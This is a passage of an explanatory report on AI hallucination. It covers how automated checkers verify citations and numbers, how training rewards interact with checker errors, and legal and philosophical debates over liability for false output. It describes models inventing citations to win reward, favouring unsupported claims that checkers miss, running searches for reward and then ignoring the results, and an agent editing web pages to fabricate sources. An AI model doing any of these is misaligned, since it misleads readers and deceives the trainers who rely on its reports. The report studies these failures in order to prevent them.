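Invented sources are the easiest failure to catch, because a program can open a link or look up a title in a catalogue. A failed search doesn't prove that a source was invented, since the page may have moved or the catalogue may be incomplete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a language model with web search to check citations. When the searches worked badly, the model failed to confirm works that existed, which inflated the count of invented ones.

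To check support, a program has to compare the claim with what the source says about the same thing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that does this for numbers in three steps:

1. It finds every value in the agent's result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each matching value, such as a column heading or file name.
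3. It repeats the comparison for ten slightly different "decoy" numbers and certifies the original only if its wording matches well and better than that of every decoy.

One paper gave a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified the number. Another claimed result, 0.1000, appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

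The table compares this checker with a simple search for the value and with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same evidence as the human annotators.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Rule-based checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

Simply searching the files for a number is almost useless as a check, because most of the unsupported numbers appear somewhere in them. The rule-based checker's approvals are fairly reliable, since 78 of the 85 numbers it certified had the right source. Its rejections are weak evidence that a number is unsupported, since 19 of the 31 numbers it rejected in the sample held back for the final test were supported. VeriScore's rejections were also less reliable than its approvals. Combining methods helps. Among numbers not used for tuning, the checker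 and Claude both accepted 52, and 51 of those were right.

Language models agree less when they judge whole papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 agent-written papers for integrity, using the same instructions and criteria as the official judge. The official judge passed 6 of the papers, and the second model passed 12.

None of these checks helps when the source is wrong, because a claim that repeats a page's mistake is still supported by that page. To catch the mistake, a program must consult other sources and choose which to trust. That choice again depends on reputation, this time the publisher's. Forethought proposes giving every source in the chain a reliability score and looking for circular citations, where pages that seem to confirm one another merely cite one another.

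Nobody can tell from a finished answer whether the model picked its source after deciding what to say. An evaluator able to rerun the model can test this by altering the source. If the evaluator changes 1819 to 1826 on the page and the model still answers 1819, the page was probably not the reason for its answer.

### Rewarding citations in training

A developer who rewards a model for appearing to cite sources may get more invented sources. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models. Some had only learned to predict text. Others had also been through post-training, in which developers train models further on example answers and human preferences. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in the first group and 56.7% in the second.

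Asking for citations led the post-trained models to invent many more of them but led the original text predictors to invent fewer, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Answer length does not explain this result, because asking for citations raised the rate of invented citations more than asking for a similarly long answer did. The additional increase was 28.4 percentage points in the corrected analysis but only 12.6 in the analysis planned beforehand.

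Naboulsi then trained a model to predict preferences from surface features of the citations, without data on whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A rater who counts links without opening them would reward the same answers, much as Anthropic's raters often favoured answers with dead links. The study does not prove that such rewards caused the models to invent sources. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise the rate of invention most where the pressure to invent sources was greatest, and it did not. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations.

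Training can instead reward only the citations that a checker accepts, but then the checker's mistakes determine which penalties work. Suppose each number in a paper earns 1 point if the checker accepts it and loses L points if not. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, an unsupported number earns 0.36 − 0.64L on average, so including it raises the expected score unless L is above about 0.56. A supported number earns 0.95 − 0.05L, which is positive for any L below 19. The rule-based checker discourages unsupported numbers once L exceeds about 0.15, but it rejects half of the supported numbers, so even these lose points on average if L is much above 1. A much wider range of penalties therefore works with Claude, even though it accepts more unsupported numbers. These acceptance rates would probably change during training, since the reward favours unsupported claims that the checker tends to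 miss.

A model can also pass an accurate checker without becoming more useful, for example by keeping to trivial truths, as in the experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues. A research agent can run searches that earn reward and then ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking and describes a training method intended to prevent it.

The method combines several rewards. One is for citing evidence consistently at each step, and an agent that answers without searching doesn't receive it. Another depends on how the agent responds when the trainer alters the evidence, which addresses the problem of sources picked after the answer. A judge model also scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. The trainer blends that score with a reward for getting the answer right, because otherwise an answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken page would get full marks.

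An agent with enough access to the web could also create the sources it cites. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They considered the risk very low for their model, WebGPT, because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. An agent that can edit or publish pages does not have that restriction, and a checker that only compares the claim with the cited page would accept the claim.

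## The case for making developers liable for false output

If an AI model's answer is wrong and nobody checks its sources, the reader bears the loss. Liability would move that loss to the model's developer, since the model itself owns nothing and cannot pay damages. The developer is also the party best able to prevent the next error, because it decides what training rewards, how thoroughly to check answers and when to release a model.

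Lawsuits also give the job of finding errors to people with a strong reason to do it. If a chatbot falsely says that a builder was convicted of fraud, the builder can show that there was no conviction and knows which company to blame. A rater with many other answers to judge lacks the builder's knowledge and motive.

### When prevention costs less than damages

Suppose a company's model makes 1,000 false accusations a year, each of which does £40,000 of harm to the person accused. For £10 million a year, the company could prevent half of them. That would spare people £20 million of harm, so the money would be well spent. But the company itself saves only the damages it would otherwise have paid. If H is the harm prevented, q the chance that a victim claims successfully and C the cost of prevention, the company gains from prevention only when

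q × H > C.

In this example, prevention would pay for itself only if q, the share of victims who win damages, were above 50%. If only one victim in a hundred won, the company would be spending £10 million to save £200,000. Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding more than the harm done, but with q at 1% they would have to award 50 times the harm before prevention paid for itself.

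Victims of false output often have little chance of winning a lawsuit, and they may never learn what a chatbot said about them because its answer appears on a stranger's screen. Suing is also expensive. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. He dropped the claim mainly because of the legal costs, according to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) ("What if AI says you committed a crime?").

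A claimant's chance of success also depends on what the law requires them to prove. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, whereas strict liability can apply however careful the company was. Strict liability makes claims easier to win and gives a company a reason to look for improvements beyond what its competitors already do.

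### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

American courts have so far applied ordinary defamation law, which usually requires some fault. The first detailed ruling came in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights campaigner. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the summary included an accusation, absent from the lawsuit, that Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl was suspicious, found within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and never published it.

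In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up.
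- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- He had not shown any harm, and had in fact conceded that he suffered none.

Walters argued that releasing a model known to produce falsehoods was negligent. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because any developer operating a model like ChatGPT would have to pay for its mistakes, however much care it took. The judge described strict liability fairly, but the objection is weak because a company can pay for the harm its product does and stay in business if the product is worth more than the harm.

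Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts "industry-leading". A better-prepared claimant might point to public accuracy records such as AA-Omniscience, where leading models differ widely in how often they give false answers. AA-Omniscience tests general knowledge, so it is weak evidence of how often models make false accusations against named people. A similar test with questions about people could show a court how far a careful developer can reduce such errors.

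In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman questions relying on industry standards, because OpenAI is prominent enough to largely set them and will probably always meet them, while smaller developers may not be able to afford to. He also thinks Walters's defamation case was too weak to show much about how a stronger one would go. Walters had no losses, and the only person known to have read the accusation did not believe it.

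### Claimants with more to show

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that the company's AI products falsely described him as a sexual abuser with a criminal record, and Google does not claim that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case.

The ruling decides only that Starbuck could conceivably win if the facts he alleges are true, which is a low bar. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* explains, he had to show that someone else might have received the statements. Part of his evidence was output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on output from an AI he called unreliable. Adams accepted that the figure might be wrong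 but would not rule it out at this stage.

She also found that the Walters case differed because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl knew, and no such evidence existed yet for the people who read about Starbuck. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google argued that its accuracy warnings defeated the claim, but Adams postponed that question because nobody had yet established which users saw which warnings.

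Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, an allegation that itself came from the chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before seeing evidence. A model's statements about its own training are poor evidence of what its developers did, because those statements can be fabricated too.

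Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims a specific financial loss, $24.7 million in 2024. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. Neither court has yet decided whether the overview was defamatory.

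These two cases remained open on 15 November 2026, when yam News last checked. None of the five disputes it followed had led a court to award damages. They included Hood's abandoned claim, the Georgia ruling and an earlier suit by Starbuck against Meta. Meta settled that suit in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum and made Starbuck an adviser on political bias and hallucinations. The settlement suggests that a company may pay to end a case it might have won, and such payments also contribute to deterrence.

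American suits are still rare. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts two more, against Google and X, as the eighth and ninth of their kind. The American financial regulator had accused the claimant, Sergii Grybniak, of fraud, but a court had ruled against him only for failing to register a sale of crypto tokens. He alleges that the companies' AI products stated that the court had found fraud, and continued to do so after he reported the error. If he can prove that, his case will be stronger than one about a single mistake. A lawyers' analysis on Mondaq advises claimants to look for evidence of repeated falsehoods, prior notice to the company, and readers who believed the output and acted on it.

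### Whose words are they?

A company can also argue that it merely passes on what others have written, and so is protected by Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that the law should not protect AI companies, because a model that assembles a new accusation word by word creates the content. Immunity for the developer would leave the victim of an invented libel with nobody to sue, whereas the victim of a libel posted on a website can at least sue the person who wrote it.

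A German court has taken a similar view of authorship. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (2026) issued an injunction against Google in case 26 O 869/26, brought by two related publishing companies. Google's AI Overviews had linked the publishers to scams, apparently confusing them with other companies. The order forbids a list of claims, including that one publisher lured customers into subscription traps and kept demanding money from people who had already paid. The court refused part of the publishers' request.

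The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the overviews summarised the results in their own words and structure, and some answered the question with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the scams. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence, holding that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because others could disprove it by further research.

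Few people open the links in an AI answer, and the linked sources may not support its claims, so accepting Google's defence would have let a company escape liability just by adding links. But the ruling is preliminary and may not last. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google, saying it plans to appeal. The injunction also awards the publishers no damages, and Google could probably comply without changing the model, by showing no overview when someone searches for the publishers.

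Germany's highest civil court ruled on a simpler text generator, Google's search suggestions, in 2013. The chairman of a food-supplement company had sued Google for suggesting "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name. Google's program drew the suggestions from other people's searches, but the court found that users would still expect them to have some basis. It held that Google did not have to screen every suggestion in advance, but once someone reported an unlawful one, it had to prevent similar ones. The Munich court went further by holding Google directly responsible for the content of its overviews.

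### What the new European product rules cover

Under European product liability law, by contrast, a claimant does not have to prove fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. The claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage.

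Claimants will also be able to get evidence more easily. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that its product was defective, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. These changes should raise the chance of a successful claim, the q in the calculation above, but only for certain kinds of loss.

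| False answer | Resulting loss | Does the Directive cover this kind of loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong dose of a medicine | The reader falls ill | Yes |
| The wrong command for a home computer | Family photos with no backup | Yes |
| The wrong deadline for a tax return | A fine | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The wrong opening date for the Menai bridge | A museum reprints a label | No, because only individuals can claim |
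| A false accusation of fraud | A damaged reputation | No, unless it causes a medically recognised illness |

Even in the first two cases, a developer might argue that the Directive does not apply, because its preamble states that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A chatbot's advice about a medicine resembles the content of an e-book, but it is also what the software produces when used as intended. The Directive will do little about false answers if courts treat such advice as information, but if they treat it as part of how a product works, a developer could be liable when its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, even if the developer was not careless.

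The new rules are due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. That date still stood on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but each country must first pass its own law, and Ireland had not yet published a draft. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted one by June. Claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait. Models already on sale stay under the old rules, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers replace their models so often that this exemption should not matter for long.

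Britain is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 to help people claim for harm caused by AI where somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law will therefore still govern most claims for defamation or financial loss.

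### False claims with no victim who can sue

Most false answers would never reach a court under any of these laws. A false claim about the Menai bridge defames no one, and a museum that spent £200 on a new label would not hire a lawyer to recover it. If ten million people each lost £2 to false answers, the total would be £20 million, but none of them would have a claim worth bringing. Group lawsuits could combine some of these losses, but the claimants would still need evidence of who relied on which answer.

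Wrong answers can also do harm that nobody can measure in money. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound helpful and confident but contain small errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. They worry more about these subtle faults, which can convince even experts, than about obvious inventions. They compare the damage to environmental harm because it builds up gradually and no single victim can point to a particular loss.

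The three researchers looked for a duty to tell the truth in European law and found only scattered ones. Scientists must not fabricate results, for example, and advertisers must not mislead consumers, but no general duty applies to a company that offers a chatbot. They see a gap between the rules for platforms and the rules for professionals. A medical chatbot draws on published sources like a health website but gives personal advice like a doctor, so neither set of rules fits it well.

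They therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to take steps to align their models with reliable sources, draw on a range of sources instead of repeating whatever appears most often in the training text, and report to public institutions on how they do this. On contentious subjects, they would also have to involve the public. The duty would not make a developer pay for every false sentence.

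A regulator could enforce such a duty without a victim. It could ask why a model keeps confusing the year work on a bridge began with the year it opened, and what the developer has done about such errors. The duty would therefore cover everyday mistakes that defamation and product liability miss. It would deter developers only if the regulator could also impose a penalty larger than the cost of reducing the errors.

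A breach of this duty is harder to define. A developer could file a long report about its sources without making its model more accurate. A limit on the measured error rate would be easier to enforce, but someone would have to choose the questions and decide the right answers. Wachter and colleagues insist that no public or private body should be the sole judge of truth. Their duty therefore concerns how developers seek and justify what their models present as true. A government that wanted to suppress criticism could do less harm with such a duty, but the duty also gives developers a less direct incentive to get facts right.

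### Warnings and blocked names

A company threatened with lawsuits will look for the cheapest way to avoid them, which may not be to make its model more accurate. In the earlier example, prevention cost £10 million a year. A line under every answer advising users to check important information costs almost nothing. If courts accept that line as a defence, claims are less likely to succeed, and the company has less reason to spend the £10 million.

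Such a warning is of very little use to a reader because it appears under true and false answers alike, so "opened in 1826" and "opened in 1819" would carry the same warning. A stated confidence of 40% would at least help the reader decide which answer to check. Wachter and colleagues also found that companies that put error warnings in small notices promoted the same products as helpful assistants.

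Goldman concludes from the Georgia ruling that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. Other courts may give warnings less weight. The Munich court did not accept that users' general distrust of AI excused Google, and the Delaware court has yet to rule on warnings. A warning could reasonably count for more with a reader like Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT invented things, than with someone who saw a false summary at the top of a search page.

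Companies can also stop a model from discussing the person who complained. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Willison (2024) listed six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

A copy of the original news report in the AI Incident Database describes a fixed filter that checked text before it reached the user and stopped it if a listed name appeared. The model itself had not learned anything about these people. Products that other businesses built on OpenAI's models through its programming interface did not have this filter, so the same names, and possibly the same false claims, could still appear in them. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argued that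 OpenAI blocked the names to avoid nuisance threats. In a comment there, Benj Edwards, who had reported the story for the technology site Ars Technica, dated the filter to April 2023, shortly after Hood's complaint.

Hood's case shows that a company can also correct a false description. By early 2024 OpenAI had corrected what the newer version of ChatGPT said about him, according to yam News, while the older version still produced an error message when asked about him.

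A filter protects the person who complained, but it also blocks true statements about that person and any statement about other people with the same name, such as David Mayer. It doesn't protect another whistleblower whom the model confuses with the criminals he exposed. A rule that makes companies liable only after someone reports a falsehood may encourage such filters, because removing one reported claim takes much less work than finding out why the model produced it. Courts could discourage this by asking whether the company had looked for similar errors about other people.

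### Speech, innovation and insurance

Fear of liability could also lead companies to withhold useful and true answers. Suppose a model answers questions about builders' records and gets 99% of them right. Each true answer is worth £2 to the person asking, and each false one does £100 of harm to a builder. On average, an answer does £1.98 of good and £1 of harm, so people are better off overall if the model answers. But if the company earns 5p per answer and pays for all the harm, it loses an average of 95p per answer and does better to refuse. Even if only one victim in ten claimed successfully, the expected damages of 10p per answer would exceed the 5p it earns.

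The strongest practical argument for protecting some false speech is that the same level of liability can be too low to make a company invest in accuracy but high enough to make it stop answering. People asking about the subjects where information matters most, such as a politician's convictions or a doctor's disciplinary record, would lose out first.

American law already accepts some uncompensated harm to avoid silencing true speech. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters counted as a public figure and could not meet this test. The test protects chatbot developers almost completely from liability for first-time errors, because nobody at the company reads the statement before the user does. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a company could be liable even under this test if it fails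 to take prompt and reasonable steps to stop a specific falsehood after someone alerts it to the problem.

AEI (2025), an American think tank, defends the Georgia ruling as good policy for innovation. It says the ruling rewards companies that warn users and work to reduce errors. A newspaper that printed ChatGPT's accusation would be more likely to lose a libel case than OpenAI would, which gives journalists a reason to check first. That division of responsibility suits newspapers, which employ people to check facts, much better than it suits a homeowner who asks a chatbot about a local builder. The homeowner may hire someone else without either the homeowner or the builder learning that the accusation was false.

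Insurance shifts the cost of an error from the developer to the insurer. If an insurer pays all claims and charges every developer the same premium, a careless developer pays no more than a careful one. If premiums depend on a model's error rate, the insurer has a reason to measure that rate and the developer has a reason to reduce it. But Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI risks from their policies. A large developer without cover would bear its own losses, so it would have more reason to prevent them. A start-up with £5 million in assets can lose no more than £5 million, even if its model does £50 million of harm. Without insurance, its victims would go largely unpaid, and it would have little reason to guard against the other £45 million of harm.

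## The objection that a model cannot be a responsible speaker

Some philosophers hold that nobody asserts the sentences a model produces, because a model has no reputation to lose and cannot answer for its words. If so, it may be a mistake to treat a model as a speaker who risks something by being wrong. A court can still make a developer pay for a false sentence without deciding whether anyone asserted it. A separate objection is that people tell the truth mainly because they are honest, so a system of checks and penalties would copy the less important part of human communication.

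### A sentence that nobody stands behind

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, imagines two people who publish identical texts after different trains of thought. It argues that the thinking still matters because a reader wants to deal with the mind behind the text. It also says that people stake some reputation on what they publicly assert, so a speaker who is wrong can admit the mistake but cannot pretend the claim was never serious.

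Listeners can also question a person who asserts something, which can show how much evidence there is. In the essay's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one accuser, not two. A reader cannot trace a model's claims like this, because the text blends unsourced material into an apparent consensus. The essay describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and recommends against sharing such text as if someone had written it.

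The point about questions is the weaker of the two. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) observes that advanced chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their claims when challenged, if imperfectly. A customer who asks a chatbot why it gave 1819 for the Menai bridge will get a reply. But Marchal and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story made to fit an answer it had already reached, so the reply may not reveal where 1819 came from.

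### Why losing credibility has to matter to the speaker

The point about reputation is harder to answer. Williams and Bayne report Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that only speakers whom listeners can sanction can make assertions. Listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may be sensitive to it, since human judgements shape them during feedback training. But they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they conclude that chatbots lose nothing when people stop believing them.

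They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to feedback, but pressing the button does not punish it, and few people would call its readings assertions.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion by considering moral responsibility. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting a claim means taking responsibility for justifying it and for acting accordingly. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave has not grasped what a speaker commits to by saying so. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot make this commitment because they cannot be morally responsible for anything. They conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe it unless one or more people accept responsibility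 for it.

The last step is questionable. Tree rings are good evidence of a tree's age, even though the tree asserts nothing and nobody takes responsibility for the rings. If a model's answers were as dependable, a reader would seem to have reason to believe them too.

Several philosophers take positions in between. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. The toddler has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only partly, so they call its answer proto-assertion and apply the term to chatbots too. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, propose the term quasi-testimony for machine output designed to resemble testimony and meet similar standards. They point out that a traveller learns the departure gate as well from a computer's announcement as from an employee's. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is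 Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would keep the ordinary meaning of testimony but treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers wherever that helps answer a question, such as when to defer to them.

### Trusting a model as one trusts an instrument

One reply to the objection is that trust does not require a responsible speaker. Marchal and colleagues take this view, which philosophers call reliabilism. They hold that a system can give people justified beliefs without understanding or intending anything, as long as its answers are reliably true. They also say an AI system has the virtues of honesty and humility if it reliably behaves honestly and humbly, whatever its internal states. On this view, a customer may trust a model that gets 98% of bridge dates right, just as drivers trust satellite navigation without knowing how it works.

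Freiman and Miller object to a version of this view because it treats reliability as something an instrument simply has. Even atomic clocks drift apart, so the body that sets standard time takes a weighted average of several, and its staff recalibrate any that stray too far. Designers can also make an instrument misleading on purpose. Carmakers set speedometers to show more than the true speed, and a call centre may choose the number in "you are third in line" to keep the caller waiting.

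A model's reliability depends on its developer, just as an instrument's depends on the people who build and maintain it. Users therefore need some way of knowing that the developer has built and maintained it well. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whose argument Freiman and Miller discuss, says that relying on a thermometer is only as reasonable as the user's own grounds for doing so, such as its track record or its maker's reputation. A public accuracy record gives a model's users grounds of this kind.

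Those grounds are weaker than a person's word in one respect, because no one has vouched for the particular claim. In an example that Freiman and Miller use to explain Goldberg's view, Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open and so vouches for that claim. When Sam's thermometer shows that his daughter's temperature is 38.2°C, its maker has vouched only for thermometers of that type. Likewise, a developer could vouch for a model's error rate on historical dates, but no one at the company has considered whether the Menai bridge opened in 1826.

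### Who could answer for the claim instead

Another reply assigns responsibility to a person or a company. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares a speaking machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour, so that the request she speaks is his. Williams and Bayne doubt that this comparison fits an ordinary chatbot, because nobody decided to tell this customer anything about the bridge. It fits better when an organisation uses a system to speak on its behalf, as when a police department has AI issue traffic fines and endorses them in advance. Even then, Williams and Bayne argue that the comparison is incomplete, because a machine that merely reads out its owner's words does less than a chatbot, while one that interprets its owner's views would need the very abilities in dispute.

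The person who publishes a model's text can take on more responsibility for it. A museum curator who checks a date in an archive and prints it on a label vouches for the date, even if a model wrote the first draft. If the curator copies the date without checking, they have put their name to it but have no more reason to believe it than the model's other readers. The essay on testimony goes further and argues that people should not post surprising model text unless they have checked it thoroughly, and that by then they know enough to write something better.

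A model could also leave responsibility for a claim's truth to its sources. In an example from Freiman and Miller, a constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, and the question passes through two more people before it reaches her. The answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way. Only the wife vouches for her health, and the others are responsible just for passing the message on accurately. A model that cites an archive is in the paperboy's position. The archive is responsible for the date, and a test of citation support checks whether the model reported it accurately. But if the cited page is itself unchecked model output, nobody in the chain vouches for the claim.

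*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) would turn this into a rule for AI systems in high-stakes fields. A system could assert or deny a claim only if it could produce a "certificate", meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". A stated confidence, even one of 99%, could form part of the certificate but would not be enough alone. The paper leaves people with the responsibility of vouching for what a system says.

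### Which proposals need a speaker

Training with an error penalty or a Brier score works whether or not the model minds being penalized. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer cannot be punished either, but it gives better readings after recalibration, which is all its owner wants from the button. The word "stake" is only a metaphor here, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

Even if a model cannot be a responsible speaker, readers can use its accuracy record to judge how far to trust it, as they would with a thermometer. The objection does affect the record's use as a deterrent. Since the model does not care about its reputation, the record can deter errors only through the developer. Liability also works through the developer, and can compensate someone for a false claim, but a company that pays damages has not vouched for anything its model wrote.

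The objection applies most strongly against readers' habit of trusting a model's "definitely" as they would a surveyor's. The word is informative only if training has tied the model's confident wording to accuracy, and readers need test results to know whether it has.

### Are people honest because others are checking?

The second objection starts from evidence that people are poor at spotting lies. Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, cites a survey in which people distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also look for the wrong signs. Most people believe that liars look away, but of 46 studies on this, 35 found no relationship, five found that liars look away more and six that they do so less. Neither training nor police experience seems to help much. Michaelian favours the explanation that a few people lie so badly that everyone notices,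 while the rest are almost undetectable.

Such checking would achieve little. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, and a listener judges 54% of the lies and 54% of the true statements correctly. The listener rejects 27 lies and 437 true statements. Of the 536 statements that remain, 23 are lies, so the share of lies has fallen only from 5% to 4.3%. If speakers lied half as often, a listener could believe everything and only 2.5% of the accepted statements would be lies.

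Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because people rarely lie, and that they rarely lie because lying has drawbacks for the liar. A liar who is caught can lose other people's trust. Most people also feel bad about lying, and lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, since the liar has to suppress what comes to mind, keep the story consistent and watch the listener's reaction. Michaelian gives the mental effort the most weight, and both the effort and the bad feeling occur even if no one discovers the lie.

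Dan Sperber, who led the original work on epistemic vigilance, replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. If vigilance works this way, lying should be rare. Listeners also need far less skill to deter lies than to detect them on the spot. If a lie gains the speaker 1 unit and being discovered loses them 20, lying is a net loss on average once the chance of eventual discovery exceeds 5%.

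Part of the disagreement is over what to call vigilance. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or third parties, and that this deters liars, but does not count it as vigilance. The other part is over how much deterrence explains. Michaelian notes that listeners often forget who told them something, which lets liars escape blame. Reboul thinks vigilance both filters out falsehoods and deters cheats, but adds that speakers can protect their reputations by avoiding detection as well as by being sincere.

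*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) offers a hypothesis that would make both sides partly right. People may have evolved a real preference for honesty because it convinced watchful partners that they were worth cooperating with. Someone could then be honest even when nobody is checking, because they inherited a preference that evolved while others were checking their ancestors.

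### Training honesty or building checks

Michaelian's view suggests making the model honest and relying less on readers to catch its errors. Developers would have to do this through training, because the guilt and effort that keep people from lying will not make a model honest on their own. There is little reason to think that a model feels bad about a falsehood, and writing "1819" takes it no more computation than writing "1826".

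One possible method would use the model's internal activity. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. They could make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting these patterns. A trainer might reward answers that agree with the patterns. But researchers dispute how far the patterns resemble beliefs, and a model trained this way might learn to change the patterns instead of its answers.

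Honesty would also leave many errors uncorrected. Michaelian considers lying but sets mistakes aside, on the plausible assumption that other people are mistaken no more often than the listener. That assumption is unsafe for language models, as their false answers on AA-Omniscience show. A model that has learned the wrong date for the Menai bridge can state it honestly. Training can more readily correct dishonest confidence, where the model has weak grounds for 1819 but presents the date as certain.

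Error penalties and the Brier-based reward aim at this. They train a disposition, as Michaelian's view recommends, but they need a checker that knows the right answer, as Sperber's view would predict. Training plays the role that evolution plays in the 2016 hypothesis. If it works, the model will admit doubt even about questions that nobody checks. Experiments must test whether the habit carries over, and the confidence training on HotpotQA carried over only partly to other kinds of question.

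Michaelian's evidence counts most heavily against plans that rely on readers to spot false answers from how they read. In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, Shieber extends the criticism from honesty to competence, arguing that people watch speakers closely but respond to qualities that have little to do with truth. Public accuracy records largely escape this criticism. Michaelian accepts that even young children make good use of a speaker's record when they have one, and objects only that listeners seldom have one. A public record would give them one, and they could still check it after forgetting which model told them what.

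## Do raters judge better when they know the record, the confidence or the source?

Showing raters a model's accuracy record, stated confidence or sources would improve training only if it helped them tell false answers from true ones. Ideally, this information would raise the detection rate, the share of false answers that raters recognise as false, without making them reject many more true ones. Making raters more suspicious of every answer is not enough, because a rater who rejected everything would catch every error but could not identify the true answers. Most of the evidence comes from students, online participants and chatbot users, not from the contractors who rate answers for developers, and some of it concerns people judging other people.

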